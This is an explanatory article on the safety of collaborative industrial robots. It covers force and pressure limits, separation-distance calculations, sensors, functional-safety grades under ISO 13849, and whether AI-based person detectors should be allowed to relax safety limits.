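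How the arm reacts to an impact also matters. The UR10e bounced back, so the force never became a lasting squeeze, while the KUKA arm swung back and forth and pressed for longer. Svarny and colleagues argue that the higher transient limit could therefore apply to the UR10e even above a table. At the more distant spot, this would permit 0.36 m/s, almost three times the 0.13 m/s that the formula allows for a trapped hand.

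Kirschner and colleagues used the formula to calculate the speed at which each of four cobots should exert 280 N on an immovable hand. They then ran the arms at about that speed and measured the peak force at a central position and at an outer one farther from the robot's base.

| Robot | Speed (m/s) | Peak force, central position (N) | Peak force, outer position (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
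| Franka Emika | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

Five of the eight readings exceeded the limit, one of them by almost 150 N. The TM5's result is particularly awkward because the team had no figure for its moving mass and used the arm's total mass instead, which should have made the formula more conservative.

When the team used a better, posture-based estimate of the Franka Emika arm's mass, the formula permitted 0.55 m/s, and the measured forces rose to 413 and 347 N. Part of the error must therefore come from something other than the mass rule. Kirschner and colleagues suggest that an accurate model would also need to include how sensitively the robot detects contact and how far it travels before it stops.

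For the back, the error was in the opposite direction. With the back treated as immovable, the measured forces were between 147 and 311 N, below the 420 N limit. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that integrators should not use the formula to estimate brief impacts on a trapped body part. They instead recommend maps of measured forces for each robot, which show integrators roughly where to start testing.

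Rustler and colleagues, by contrast, write that the formula hugely overestimates real forces. Their UR10e struck a clamped measuring device 60 times at 0.4 m/s. After they corrected for a foam pad on the device, the force averaged 117 N (standard deviation 53 N). Their two versions of the calculation had predicted 175 and 210 N.

This is weaker evidence than the other two experiments. The impacts were all at one spot, and the team had added the foam to keep the robot's safety system from interrupting the trials. The readings also varied so much that some impacts probably exceeded the 140 N limit, even though the average did not. Rustler and colleagues describe the work as a demonstration that the method is feasible, not a complete safety validation.

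The two teams also started from different masses for the same model of arm, the UR10e. Svarny and colleagues used 15 kg, which included a protective skin on the arm, and Kirschner and colleagues used 10.9 kg. Kirschner and colleagues tested four arms and found reliable joint masses from the manufacturer only for the UR10e, so an integrator may not have the numbers that the rule requires.

None of these experiments tested the human half of the model, because the measuring devices used a linear spring in place of tissue. Unlike a linear spring, real tissue changes stiffness depending on how far and how fast it is compressed. In *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) list further omissions, including friction, sideways forces, damping, repeated impacts and the growth of the contact area as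 tissue deforms, but do not estimate how much each one matters.

Measurement is a better guide than the formula, but it also has errors. *Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety* (2021), from IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, reports that devices from different makers typically differ by 5 to 10% in the peak force they record. At 280 N, that is 14 to 28 N, so an installation that only just passes with one device may fail with another.

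### What the limits cost

The most visible drawback of these limits is lower speed. Gingras and colleagues give a typical tool speed of 1 m/s for the UR5e, a popular cobot, and note that it runs slower in full collaborative mode. Small conventional arms in FANUC's LR Mate series have a calculated maximum of 11 m/s. Few tasks call for that top speed, so the comparison overstates the difference, but the gap is large.

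The speed limit depends on what the integrator knows about possible contact. Zanella and colleagues calculated permitted speeds across the workspace of a Franka Emika arm without a payload. If the control system tracks the arm's posture and can establish that the robot could hit only a person's back, and that the person has room to recoil, the average limit is 1.77 m/s. Using the standard's mass rule instead of the mass calculated from the arm's posture lowers this to about 1.0 m/s, and allowing for the person being trapped lowers it to about 0.5 m/s.

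If the system cannot rule out contact with the face, the limit falls to 0.10 m/s, about 6% of the original figure. Most industrial installations cannot track people closely enough to distinguish these cases, so firms that use power and force limiting often have to plan for the worst one.

Slowing the arm does not lengthen a job by the same proportion, because the robot is only part of the process. In *Benchmarking human-robot collaborative assembly tasks* (2024), volunteers took about 120 seconds on average to assemble a product by hand and about 205 seconds with a robot's help. Speed limits were one reason, and another was that the robot had to line up screws slowly, which would have taken time in a fenced cell too. The robot took even longer working alone. Zanella and colleagues cite earlier research in which collaboration cut cycle times by up to half compared with all-human work, so the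 effect evidently depends on the task.

Unnecessary stops also slow the work. Integrators commonly set a cobot to stop at any touch, even one well within the limits. Rustler and colleagues compared this setting with a method that estimates the force of each collision from the formula and stops the robot only if the estimate exceeds the limit. They tested both on a UR10e covered in touch-sensitive skin, which hit three hanging buckets of stones and one clamped device during a mock pick-and-place task.

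At 600 mm/s, the task took 14.5 seconds with the usual setting and 8 seconds with the new method, which used the posture-based mass. At 400 mm/s, the times were 21 and 6.3 seconds. With the new method, the arm finished sooner at 400 mm/s because it stopped about once per task, compared with about four times at 600 mm/s.

The savings are so large partly because the arm hit something four times in every cycle. In a well-designed work cell, contact should be rare, so a robot loses little by stopping when it happens. Letting an arm continue after a collision also requires a reliable estimate of the force, and the experiments by Kirschner and colleagues cast doubt on such estimates.

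Testing also takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find the highest safe speed for one contact point and one body part, which comes to about 5.2 hours for three contact points and two body parts. Any change to the cell requires new measurements, so they argue that frequent product changes, one of the main attractions of cobots, become uneconomical.

Engineers are trying to raise the permitted speed by making arms behave on contact as if they were lighter. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that does this by making the arm yield, and they report higher permitted speeds in simulation. Gingras and colleagues calculate that motors with a fluid-based clutch, which disconnects the heavy spinning rotor from the joint, could reduce the effective mass of an arm shaped like the UR5e by a factor of two to six.

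Firms can also combine force limiting with distance monitoring, so that the arm slows only when somebody is near. In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) tested this with a KUKA arm, a depth camera and software that located the operator's body. The arm stopped only if the operator's head came too close. It completed a mock task more efficiently with both methods than with either alone.

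## How does a robot keep its distance when contact is not allowed?

A force limit doesn't protect people from a robot that holds a blade or a hot nozzle. Such a robot must stop before anyone can touch it, using speed and separation monitoring. Walter, Bexten and colleagues (2022), in *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*, preferred this method to force limiting for a robot that fastens collars on aircraft fuselages, because it covers more of the tool's hazards, including non-mechanical ones.

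### The separation distance

Between the moment a person comes within the sensor's range and the moment the robot stands still, both of them keep moving. The required distance is the ground they can cover in that time, plus allowances for error. ISO/TS 15066 expresses it as a sum, which Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, explain term by term:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

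- S_h is the distance the person covers. At a constant speed v_h it equals v_h × (T_r + T_s), where T_r is the system's reaction time and T_s the robot's stopping time.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers towards the person before it begins to brake, v_r × T_r.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a body part can get past the sensor before the sensor reacts.
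- Z_d and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the system does not measure the person's speed, the integrator has to assume the person moves at 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s when the distance is below half a metre. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard puts the distance formulas in a binding annex, while the annex with the force and pressure limits remains non-binding.

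Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, the arm then takes 0.4 s and 0.2 m to stop, and the allowances add 0.2 m. The table gives the separation distance needed in this case and when one value changes at a time, assuming that the arm brakes at a constant rate.

| Distance (m) | Example | Stopping time doubled | Reaction time doubled | Robot at half speed |
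|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, S_h | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Robot before braking, S_r | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Robot while braking, S_s | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Allowances, C + Z_d + Z_r | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | **1.30** | **2.14** | **1.56** | **0.78** |

The person's walking accounts for most of the distance. Doubling the stopping time adds 0.84 m, and only 0.2 m of that comes from the arm's longer braking path. If the arm can reach 1 m from its base in every direction and the integrator guards a circle around it, the guarded area grows from about 17 to 31 square metres.

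Keeping the robot and worker apart also makes the job take longer. In the fuselage example, a worker follows the robot along the part and finishes what it cannot reach. The larger the gap between them, the less they can work in parallel and the longer the worker needs after the robot has finished.

The accuracy of the calculated separation distance depends on the stopping figures used. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, a 2021 survey of sensors, calculates 0.236 m for a UR10e moving at 5 m/s, before allowances for the intrusion distance and the error in the person's position. It assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 s over 50 mm, but an arm that brakes at a constant rate from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 250 mm, five times as far. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) assumes a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking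 at 2.5 m/s² and a minimum gap of 0.25 m for the same model of arm. Those values give about 1.5 m at only 1 m/s.

Manufacturers publish tables of braking performance for sample payloads, speeds and arm extensions. Walter and colleagues describe these figures as typically conservative, because many factors affect braking.

### The simpler formula for fixed safeguards

When a fixed light curtain or floor scanner guards the whole area that the robot can reach, the integrator can use the general machinery standard ISO 13855. Its formula, until the latest edition, was

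S = K × T + C

where K is the approach speed, T the total time until the machine stops, and C the intrusion distance. K is 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand. The robot's own movement does not appear, because the integrator measures S from the edge of the zone that the robot can reach.

For a light curtain, Bricher and Müller give C = 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. With d = 30 mm and T = 0.5 s, the hand speed gives S = 1,000 + 128 = 1,128 mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, the integrator may recalculate using walking speed under the standard, which gives 928 mm. The recalculated distance may not be less than 500 mm.

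Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, describes the changes in the 2024 edition. The formula is now S = K × T + D_DS + Z, where D_DS replaces C and Z is a new supplement for effects such as measurement error and brake wear. If the integrator measures T, they must use the highest of ten readings. For machines whose dangerous parts change position, the formula has an additional term for that movement. In the example above, this term is 0.3 m, the same as S_r and S_s together.

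ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the new Part 2, still refers to the older 2010 edition of ISO 13855.

The approach speeds in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current ISO 13855, do not account for running, jumping or falling, and the standard applies only to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in the half second that the arm in the example needs to react and stop, which is more than the example's total of 1.3 m.

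### What the sensors detect and what they miss

A light curtain is a row of parallel beams between two posts, and the robot stops when something interrupts a beam. The curtain no longer detects a person who has stepped through it, so ISO 13855 calls for further measures to keep the machine from restarting while somebody is inside. People can also reach over, under or between the beams. The trade publication Controls Drives Automation reports that the standard's 2024 edition bases the intrusion allowance on those three paths.

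A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The integrator can define fields on the floor around the robot. A common layout has three zones, which *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes as green for full speed, yellow for reduced speed and red for a stop. A scanner near the floor detects legs but not arms, so the distance calculation needs a generous intrusion allowance for someone who stands just outside a field and leans across it. The scanner also cannot distinguish a person from a passing cart.

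Cameras can locate the whole body. A technical specification for protective devices with stereo cameras appeared in 2022, and Parma and colleagues write that certified systems for tracking people have begun to reach the market. The main weakness of cameras is that they miss anything blocked from view, such as a person behind a machine or an arm hidden by the torso.

Distance measurements also become less accurate farther from the camera. Bricher and Müller tested four image-recognition methods with an ordinary depth camera and compared the results with those of a motion-capture system that tracked markers on a person's body. Up to 4 m from the camera, the methods that located individual body parts measured depth to within about 15 cm. At 6 m, the error for some body parts exceeded half a metre. In certain poses, the software did not detect the person at all. The delay from processing the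 images also increased the required distance by up to 1.4 m.

Radar measures distance with radio waves and does not depend on lighting. It also directly measures how fast something is approaching, which a camera has to work out from successive images. But its picture is coarse, and it locates a whole person much better than it locates a hand. Parma and colleagues used radar to cross-check the position from their camera.

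Each type of sensor has different blind spots, so integrators often combine several types. The sensors must also meet a reliability grade, because a scanner that fails unnoticed offers no protection.

### Monitored standstill

A robot can stop in three ways. It can cut power at once and let mechanical brakes halt the joints, brake under control and then switch off, or brake under control and keep its motors powered. Monitored standstill begins after the third kind of stop, and the control system cuts the power if the arm moves.

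A robot that stops while a worker is close can restart quickly once the worker leaves. For example, a robot brings a 40 kg casting to a bench and stops. A worker steps in, fits the seals and steps out, and the robot carries on without anyone switching it back on. The arm must be at rest before the worker can touch it, so the distance formula applies here too. The sensors must also confirm that nobody has stayed behind before the robot restarts.

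The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 called this function a safety-rated monitored stop. Walter and colleagues point out that separation monitoring cannot prevent a person from walking into a robot that has already stopped. A hot tool or a sharp workpiece therefore remains a hazard after the robot stops. The function also suits an arm bolted to the floor better than a robot that must keep moving to stay upright.

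The space an arm needs to stop depends on the kind of stop. When the mechanical brakes take over, the arm may leave its planned path. Walter and colleagues therefore calculate the volume the arm could sweep through if its joints braked in any combination. This volume is usually larger than the volume for an ideal controlled stop, but it also covers a power failure.

### Combining distance with force limits

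For a given distance d between the person and the robot, the formula can be solved for speed, which gives the fastest that the arm may move towards the person. Parma and colleagues write it as

v_max = √(v_h² + (a × T_r)² − 2a × (C − d)) − a × T_r − v_h

where a is the arm's braking deceleration and C here includes all the allowances. With the values from the worked example (a = 2.5 m/s²), the arm may move at 1.56 m/s when the person is 2 m away, at 1.0 m/s at 1.3 m and at 0.52 m/s at 0.8 m. At 0.36 m, it has to stand still.

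If the arm and its tool are also suitable for power and force limiting, the arm does not have to stop when a person comes close. In the previous section's example, the speed limit for contact with a trapped chest was 0.23 m/s. When the person is closer than about 0.54 m, the distance rule alone would require a lower speed, but the arm can continue at 0.23 m/s. An arm moving at 1 m/s also needs a separation of only 1.14 m instead of 1.3 m, because it has to slow down before contact rather than stop. If the person's head is within reach, the arm would need a much lower speed or a full stop.

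Bricher and Müller tested such a combination on a KUKA LBR iiwa arm that tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs on the same block. The arm ran at up to 1.6 m/s when the worker was far away. When a body part came too close, it slowed to a speed that met the force and pressure limits for lasting contact, which the team had measured beforehand. The best of the four recognition methods shortened the robot's cycle by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner that triggered the same kind of slowdown, and by as much as 35% compared with an arm that ran slowly all the time.

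The test involved one person, one task and ten repetitions per method, and Bricher and Müller describe it as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. Their distance calculation is also lenient because it allows only 5 mm for the robot's own movement, based on the 3 ms needed to read the arm's position. The formula also counts the distance the arm can move at high speed while the computer processes the camera image. Including that movement would increase the required distance and reduce the time saved.

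### Adjusting speed continuously

Fixed scanner zones are sized for a person walking straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s, but someone who is standing still or walking away needs much less room. The formula also allows measured speeds, so a system that tracks people can keep the robot running for longer.

Parma and colleagues do this with a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that keeps a system inside a set of safe states. The designer defines a quantity h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary. The controller then accepts only commands that satisfy

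dh/dt ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a constant. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it.

In this design, h is the smallest predicted gap between the person and the robot if the robot began an emergency stop now, minus 0.25 m. The prediction uses the person's measured speed and acceleration. With γ set to 9.65 per second, h may shrink at up to 0.97 m/s when it is 10 cm, but at only 0.10 m/s when it is 1 cm.

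The tests used a UR10e hanging from the ceiling, a stereo camera that tracked 18 points on the body, and the radar. For the main comparison, the team simulated 15,000 seconds (a little over four hours) of pick-and-place work using recorded movements of a person. The standard method applied the v_max formula with a constant approach speed of 1.6 m/s. One version of the new controller let the arm swerve around the person, and the other kept it close to its planned path and slowed it when needed.

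| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached | Average speed, as a share of the planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speed limit | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier function, arm may swerve | 994 | 63% | not applicable |
| Barrier function, arm stays near its path | 789 | 93% | 81% |

The version that stayed near its path completed 19 times as many laps as the standard method. That ratio depends as much on the scenario as on the controller. With these settings, the standard method stops the arm whenever the person is within about half a metre, whichever way they are moving, so it can only do this badly if the person is near the arm most of the time. The laps are also not quite equivalent, since an arm that misses 7% of its planned points may fail to pick up some of its parts.

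Parma and colleagues conclude that their approach mathematically guarantees safety, but their live test with a person shows that the guarantee is conditional. At times, the gap fell below the permitted minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had moved faster than predicted and the arm could not reverse immediately. The team suggests increasing the 0.25 m minimum, which would give up some of the gain. Assuming a constant human speed of 1.6 m/s is wasteful, but it does not depend on predicting what a person will do in the next half second.

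Walter and colleagues describe another difficulty with live measurement. A worker's hand can briefly move faster than 2 m/s while the body stays in place. A system that assumes the hand will keep moving at that speed requires far too much distance, so it must account for how far the arm can reach.

The guarantee also depends on how closely the robot follows the controller's commands. *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions*, a 2026 paper that feeds radar's direct measurement of closing speed into such a controller, makes this point about robots that accept only speed commands.

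### Gains in working factories

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, took a more modest approach in two cells that were already in production. Each cell had a laser scanner with an inner protective field, which stops the robot, and an outer warning field. Between the two boundaries, the robot's speed rises linearly with the person's distance, from zero at the inner boundary to full speed at the outer one. If the boundaries are at 1.3 and 2.3 m, for example, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.8 m away.

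A large protective field lets the robot run fast, but people who are only walking past step into it and stop the robot. A smaller field avoids these stops, but the robot must then run slower or brake harder, and a heavy load limits how hard it can brake. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which the cell's designer does not know in advance.

The team mounted a camera in each cell and recorded where people went over several shifts. Software replayed these movements against a range of sizes for the scanner's field, counted the stops each would have caused, and picked the size that would have lost the least time. The result was only a proposal for the safety engineer to review, and the camera never controlled the robot, so a tracking error could make the proposal worse but could not disable the scanner.

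The protective distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m in one cell, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. Bajrami and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier laboratory method that adjusted the zones continuously. That method cut task time by up to 26.5% compared with a similar method and by 60.8% compared with fixed zones. Confidentiality agreements kept Bajrami's team from publishing the full data, and they regard the figures from two cells as only indicative.

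Bajrami and colleagues could not find a third company to take part. Firms worried about data protection, and the two that did join were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. They cite a survey of German integrators in which 66% expected safety data to help with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell that was already running. They conclude that such methods are most useful at the planning stage, before anyone has approved the cell.

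## How reliable must the safety functions be, and may AI perform them?

Keeping a robot away from people requires the sensor, the controller and the brakes to all work when somebody gets too close. Any of them can fail, so the standards also limit how often that may happen. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on such equipment working correctly.

### A chain that detects, decides and reacts

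A safety function is a function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. One example is stopping the arm when someone enters the work cell. A sensor detects the person, a safety controller determines the response, and switches or brakes stop the arm. If any of these parts fails, the arm may keep moving.

A failure counts as dangerous only if it puts people at risk. If a wire in a light curtain breaks and the robot stops, the firm loses production but nobody is at risk. If a switch welds shut and can no longer cut the motors' power, the failure is dangerous because the robot runs normally until somebody needs to stop it and can't.

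ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, grades each safety function by its average probability of dangerous failure per hour. The grades, called performance levels (PL), run from a to e.

| Performance level | Probability of dangerous failure per hour | Average time to one dangerous failure, running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
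| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | more than 1,140 years |

If dangerous failures are hundreds of years apart on average, a machine that may last twenty years will probably never have one, but a large fleet will. Ten thousand robots that each run 4,000 hours a year, with one safety function at the weakest end of PL d, would have about 40 dangerous failures a year. A failure injures someone only if a person relies on the function before anybody finds the fault.

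A parallel standard, IEC 62061, instead uses safety integrity levels (SIL), which run from 1 to 3 for machinery. SIL 2 corresponds to PL d and SIL 3 to PL e.

### What redundancy and self-checks contribute

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, list what goes into the grade:

- the category, which describes how the parts are arranged and whether a second channel can do the job if one fails
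- the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel
- the diagnostic coverage, meaning the share of dangerous faults that the system finds by itself
- the resistance to common-cause failures, such as a power surge that disables both channels at once

A simplified calculation shows how these interact. Suppose a single channel fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is PL c. With a second, identical channel, the function fails only when both channels have failed. Without self-checks, the first fault stays hidden and leaves the system with a single working channel, and over a 20-year life the average probability of a dangerous failure is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the system finds 99% of faults and stops the machine each time, the figure falls a hundredfold, to about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

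This assumes that the channels fail independently. Ding and colleagues cite a conservative assumption that 10% of dangerous failures affect both channels together. In the example, that adds 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour to the dangerous failure rate, about fifty times the rest, and lowers the function to PL d. Adding more copies of the same part would help little, but using a different technology in each channel makes it less likely that one cause will disable both.

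For parts that wear out, the time to failure depends on use. A contactor, the heavy-duty switch that cuts a motor's power, has a rating called B10_D, the number of operations by which a tenth of samples have failed dangerously. The standard estimates the mean time to dangerous failure in years as

MTTF_D = B10_D / (0.1 × n)

where n is the number of operations per year. With a rating of two million operations and 80,000 operations a year, the result is 250 years. If the firm changes the process so that the contactor switches six times as often, the result is 42 years. The same part in the same cabinet may then no longer support the same grade.

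### A worked example: the emergency stop

Ding and colleagues at Siemens quote the company's published calculation for an emergency stop. The button has two contacts, and an input module compares their signals. The controller then tells an output module to open two contactors, either of which can cut the power, and checks that both have opened.

| Link | Parts | Probability of dangerous failure per hour | Share of total |
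|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 12% |
| Evaluation | Input module, controller and output module | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 68% |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 20% |
| **Total** | | **7.35 × 10⁻⁹** | |

The probabilities add up because the whole function fails if any link fails. The total is far below 10⁻⁷, so the function reaches PL e. This total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation.

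Adding the probabilities also means that the least reliable part largely determines the total. If a sensor with a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ replaced the button, the total would be about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is PL d, and a better controller would hardly lower it.

These failure rates are approximate and depend on the calculation method. IEC 62061 gives 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the same equipment, mostly because it rates the two contactors as five times as likely to fail. Both results earn the top grade, and the figures are used mainly to sort safety functions into grades. Ding and colleagues stress that the figures apply only to these components, so a real cell needs its own calculation. A balancing humanoid has no equivalent of the contactors, because cutting its power makes it fall.

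An emergency stop only supplements other protection, because someone has to notice the danger and press the button. In a typical cell, the main protection is the automatic protective stop that a light curtain or scanner triggers, and the same arithmetic applies to it.

### Which grade a robot needs

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 set one general requirement, PL d, for the safety functions of every industrial robot. The 2025 edition distinguishes two classes, as Hartmann and colleagues describe.

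| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the manipulator | up to 10 kg | any robot that exceeds at least one Class I limit |
| Maximum force | up to 50 N | |
| Maximum speed | up to 250 mm/s | |
| Required grade | PL b or SIL 1 | PL d or SIL 2 |

Hartmann and colleagues think the purpose is to make safety systems cheaper for small robots. At the upper ends of their bands, PL b allows ten times as many dangerous failures as PL d. The argument for accepting this is that a failure matters less when the robot can do little damage. A 10 kg arm moving at 250 mm/s carries about 0.3 joules, compared with 13.6 joules for the arm in the earlier example that was allowed to strike a hand at 1.35 m/s. The 50 N force limit is also below the lowest quasi-static limit in the table of body regions, 65 N for the face. A binding annex prescribes how to measure the force, so manufacturers cannot simply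 declare that an arm meets the limit.

However, the class describes the arm without a tool. A force of 50 N through an edge of 0.2 cm² produces 250 N/cm², which exceeds the quasi-static pressure limit for the back of the hand. If the integrator mounts a blade on a Class I arm, the risk assessment for the whole application may therefore require a higher performance level than PL b.

The integrator needs data from the manufacturer to do that calculation, so the new edition requires the robot's handbook to give the performance level, failure probability, diagnostic coverage and response time of every safety function.

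### Protecting the settings

A safety function's failure probability does not account for somebody changing its settings. Suppose an integrator limits an arm to 0.23 m/s because it could trap a person's chest, and an intruder on the factory network raises the limit to 1 m/s. The speed monitoring still has the same failure probability, but it now enforces the wrong limit.

The 2011 edition did not mention cybersecurity. Under the 2025 edition, according to Hartmann and colleagues, the robot's manufacturer has to assess cyber threats, secure the communication interfaces and provide a way to check who is logging in. If the assessment finds that a threat could endanger people, the manufacturer must also use encrypted protocols. The handbook has to describe these protections and list what the employer must arrange on site, such as rules on who may have access.

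The rules for software settings and data links also protect against ordinary errors. When someone configures the safety functions, the system generates a checksum, a short code calculated from the settings. If the integrator records it at acceptance, a technician can later compare codes to see whether the settings have changed. The checksum does not prevent changes, so it is useful only if someone checks it. For safety messages sent over a network, the standard requires measures against corrupted data, delayed data and false messages that pass for genuine ones.

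### A detector can fail without breaking

Everything so far concerns equipment that breaks or is tampered with. A camera system trained on example images to recognise people can also miss a person when every component is working, as happened in Bricher and Müller's tests.

A systematic failure is one that comes from the design. It happens every time the triggering conditions occur, and only a change to the design removes it. Ordinary software has systematic failures too, but engineers have established ways of avoiding them, starting with a specification that the programmer follows and the tester checks the software against. A learned detector gets its behaviour from data and has no complete specification of what a person looks like.

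ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) explains why the safety of AI models is hard to demonstrate. If the training data leave out an important case, the model is wrong about it. Adding more everyday examples can make this worse by pulling the model towards common situations and away from rare, critical ones. A model that keeps learning after release also drifts from the behaviour its developer tested.

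Testing alone cannot easily make up for the missing specification. PL d requires a rate of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit, a developer needs about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. This would take about 340 years with one installation, or three and a half years with a hundred. Strictly speaking, the developer would have to restart the count after retraining the model.

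The required accuracy is also very high. If people enter a robot's space ten times an hour, and each missed person counts as a dangerous failure, the detector may miss no more than one person in ten million to meet PL d. The standards do not define PL d this way, but the calculation shows how far a detector that is right 99.9% of the time falls short of what they require of other equipment.

### The case for keeping AI out

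Michael Bearman, chief safety officer of the warehouse automation company Vecna Robotics (MarketScale, *Robot Safety Is a Survival Skill, Not a Perk*), argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* that AI may steer a robot but must not decide whether it stops for a worker. He says an independent layer must make that decision, monitoring distance and speed by fixed rules that an engineer can verify, and must work even when the navigation software has misread the scene.

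Bearman argues that nobody can guarantee a learned safety system will fail safely without knowing how it will behave in every situation. He also compares such a system's errors to the facts that chatbots sometimes invent, but notes that a warehouse vehicle may weigh 3,000 pounds (about 1,360 kg). This second argument is weaker, because a person detector chooses between a few answers and does not compose text.

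Fixed, verifiable rules have a weakness too, because they protect people only from hazards that somebody has thought of. In 2018, a warehouse robot in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The robot had done what its designers intended, but its safety system took no account of what it was carrying. Bearman uses the case to show why each site needs its own risk assessment.

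Some makers of AI-controlled robots take a similar view. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who runs the Italian humanoid maker, distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. His company combines AI with separate safety-critical controls and a skin of sensors that detect contact and proximity.

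### The case for letting AI in

A laser scanner cannot tell a person from a cart, which rarely matters in a tidy cell but can bring work to a halt in a cluttered warehouse.

The chip maker NVIDIA argues that safety methods designed for structured spaces no longer work as robots leave their cages, and that safety has to rely on AI. In June 2026, it launched Halos for Robotics, which includes computer hardware, an operating system and reference designs for safety systems that contain AI.

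The hardware, a computer module called IGX Thor, runs the AI on one part of the chip and the safety decisions on another. This second part, the "safety island", has its own power supply, clocks and connections. NVIDIA describes it as suitable for functions up to SIL 3, a rating that covers the reliability of the processor but not how well a neural network recognises people.

NVIDIA's main example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, and it crawls or stops. The reference design adds cameras around the loading area and works in four steps:

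1. AI software detects and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images, and reports events such as a person entering the loading area.
2. A monitor checks whether the images are still reliable. It looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and conditions unlike those in the training data, such as dimmed lights.
3. Another program combines the reports from several cameras and passes on only those that are recent and sufficiently certain.
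4. A simple program on the safety island decides what the forklift may do. If the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, it switches off the forklift's own safety sensing. It switches the sensing back on when a worker enters or when the monitor reports a problem.

The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building Halos into its system for detecting people. NVIDIA claims that safety and productivity no longer conflict, but it presents no measurements of missed workers, and the two still conflict in the trailer example. If the cameras miss a worker in an image that looks normal, the monitor reports nothing, and the forklift keeps moving with its own protection switched off.

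### How to limit the damage from a missed person

The two sides disagree more about how much authority to give AI than about whether to use it. If a learned detector can only make the robot more cautious, its errors do little harm. For example, a laser scanner with a PL d stop function can guard the area around an arm, while a camera watches farther out and slows the arm early so that the scanner rarely has to stop it. If the camera misses someone, the scanner still stops the arm in time, so the designer does not have to prove how accurate the camera is.

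However, when the detector can relax a limit, as in the trailer, missing a person removes protection, so the detector is part of the safety function whatever the designer calls it. The largest productivity gains come from relaxing limits in this way. Parma and colleagues' experimental controller, for example, outperformed the standard method because it relied on measurements of where a person was and how they were moving. A conventional layer that overruled it whenever a person came near would remove much of that advantage.

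Developers who want the gain can reduce the risk in several ways. One is to add a second detector based on a different technology. Suppose a camera system and a radar each miss one person in a thousand. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person one time in a million. But if just 2% of the camera's misses have a cause that also defeats the radar, such as a pallet hiding the person, both miss about one person in 50,000. This common-cause problem is worse for two copies of the same network, which have all the same weaknesses.

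Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, run perception, computing and control in two parallel channels on inexpensive processors. They aim for PL d and Category 3, in which a single fault does not disable the safety function. They describe the result as a path towards those grades, not as a certified system. Two channels protect well against a failed processor, but they protect against missing a person only to the extent that both channels don't make the same detection errors.

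Monitoring the input covers another group of errors, those with a visible cause such as steam or failing light. It helps only if the machine has a safe state to return to. The forklift can fall back on its own sensors, and an arm can stop or slow to a speed at which contact is tolerable. The fallback must also be quick, because every tenth of a second of delay adds to the required separation distance.

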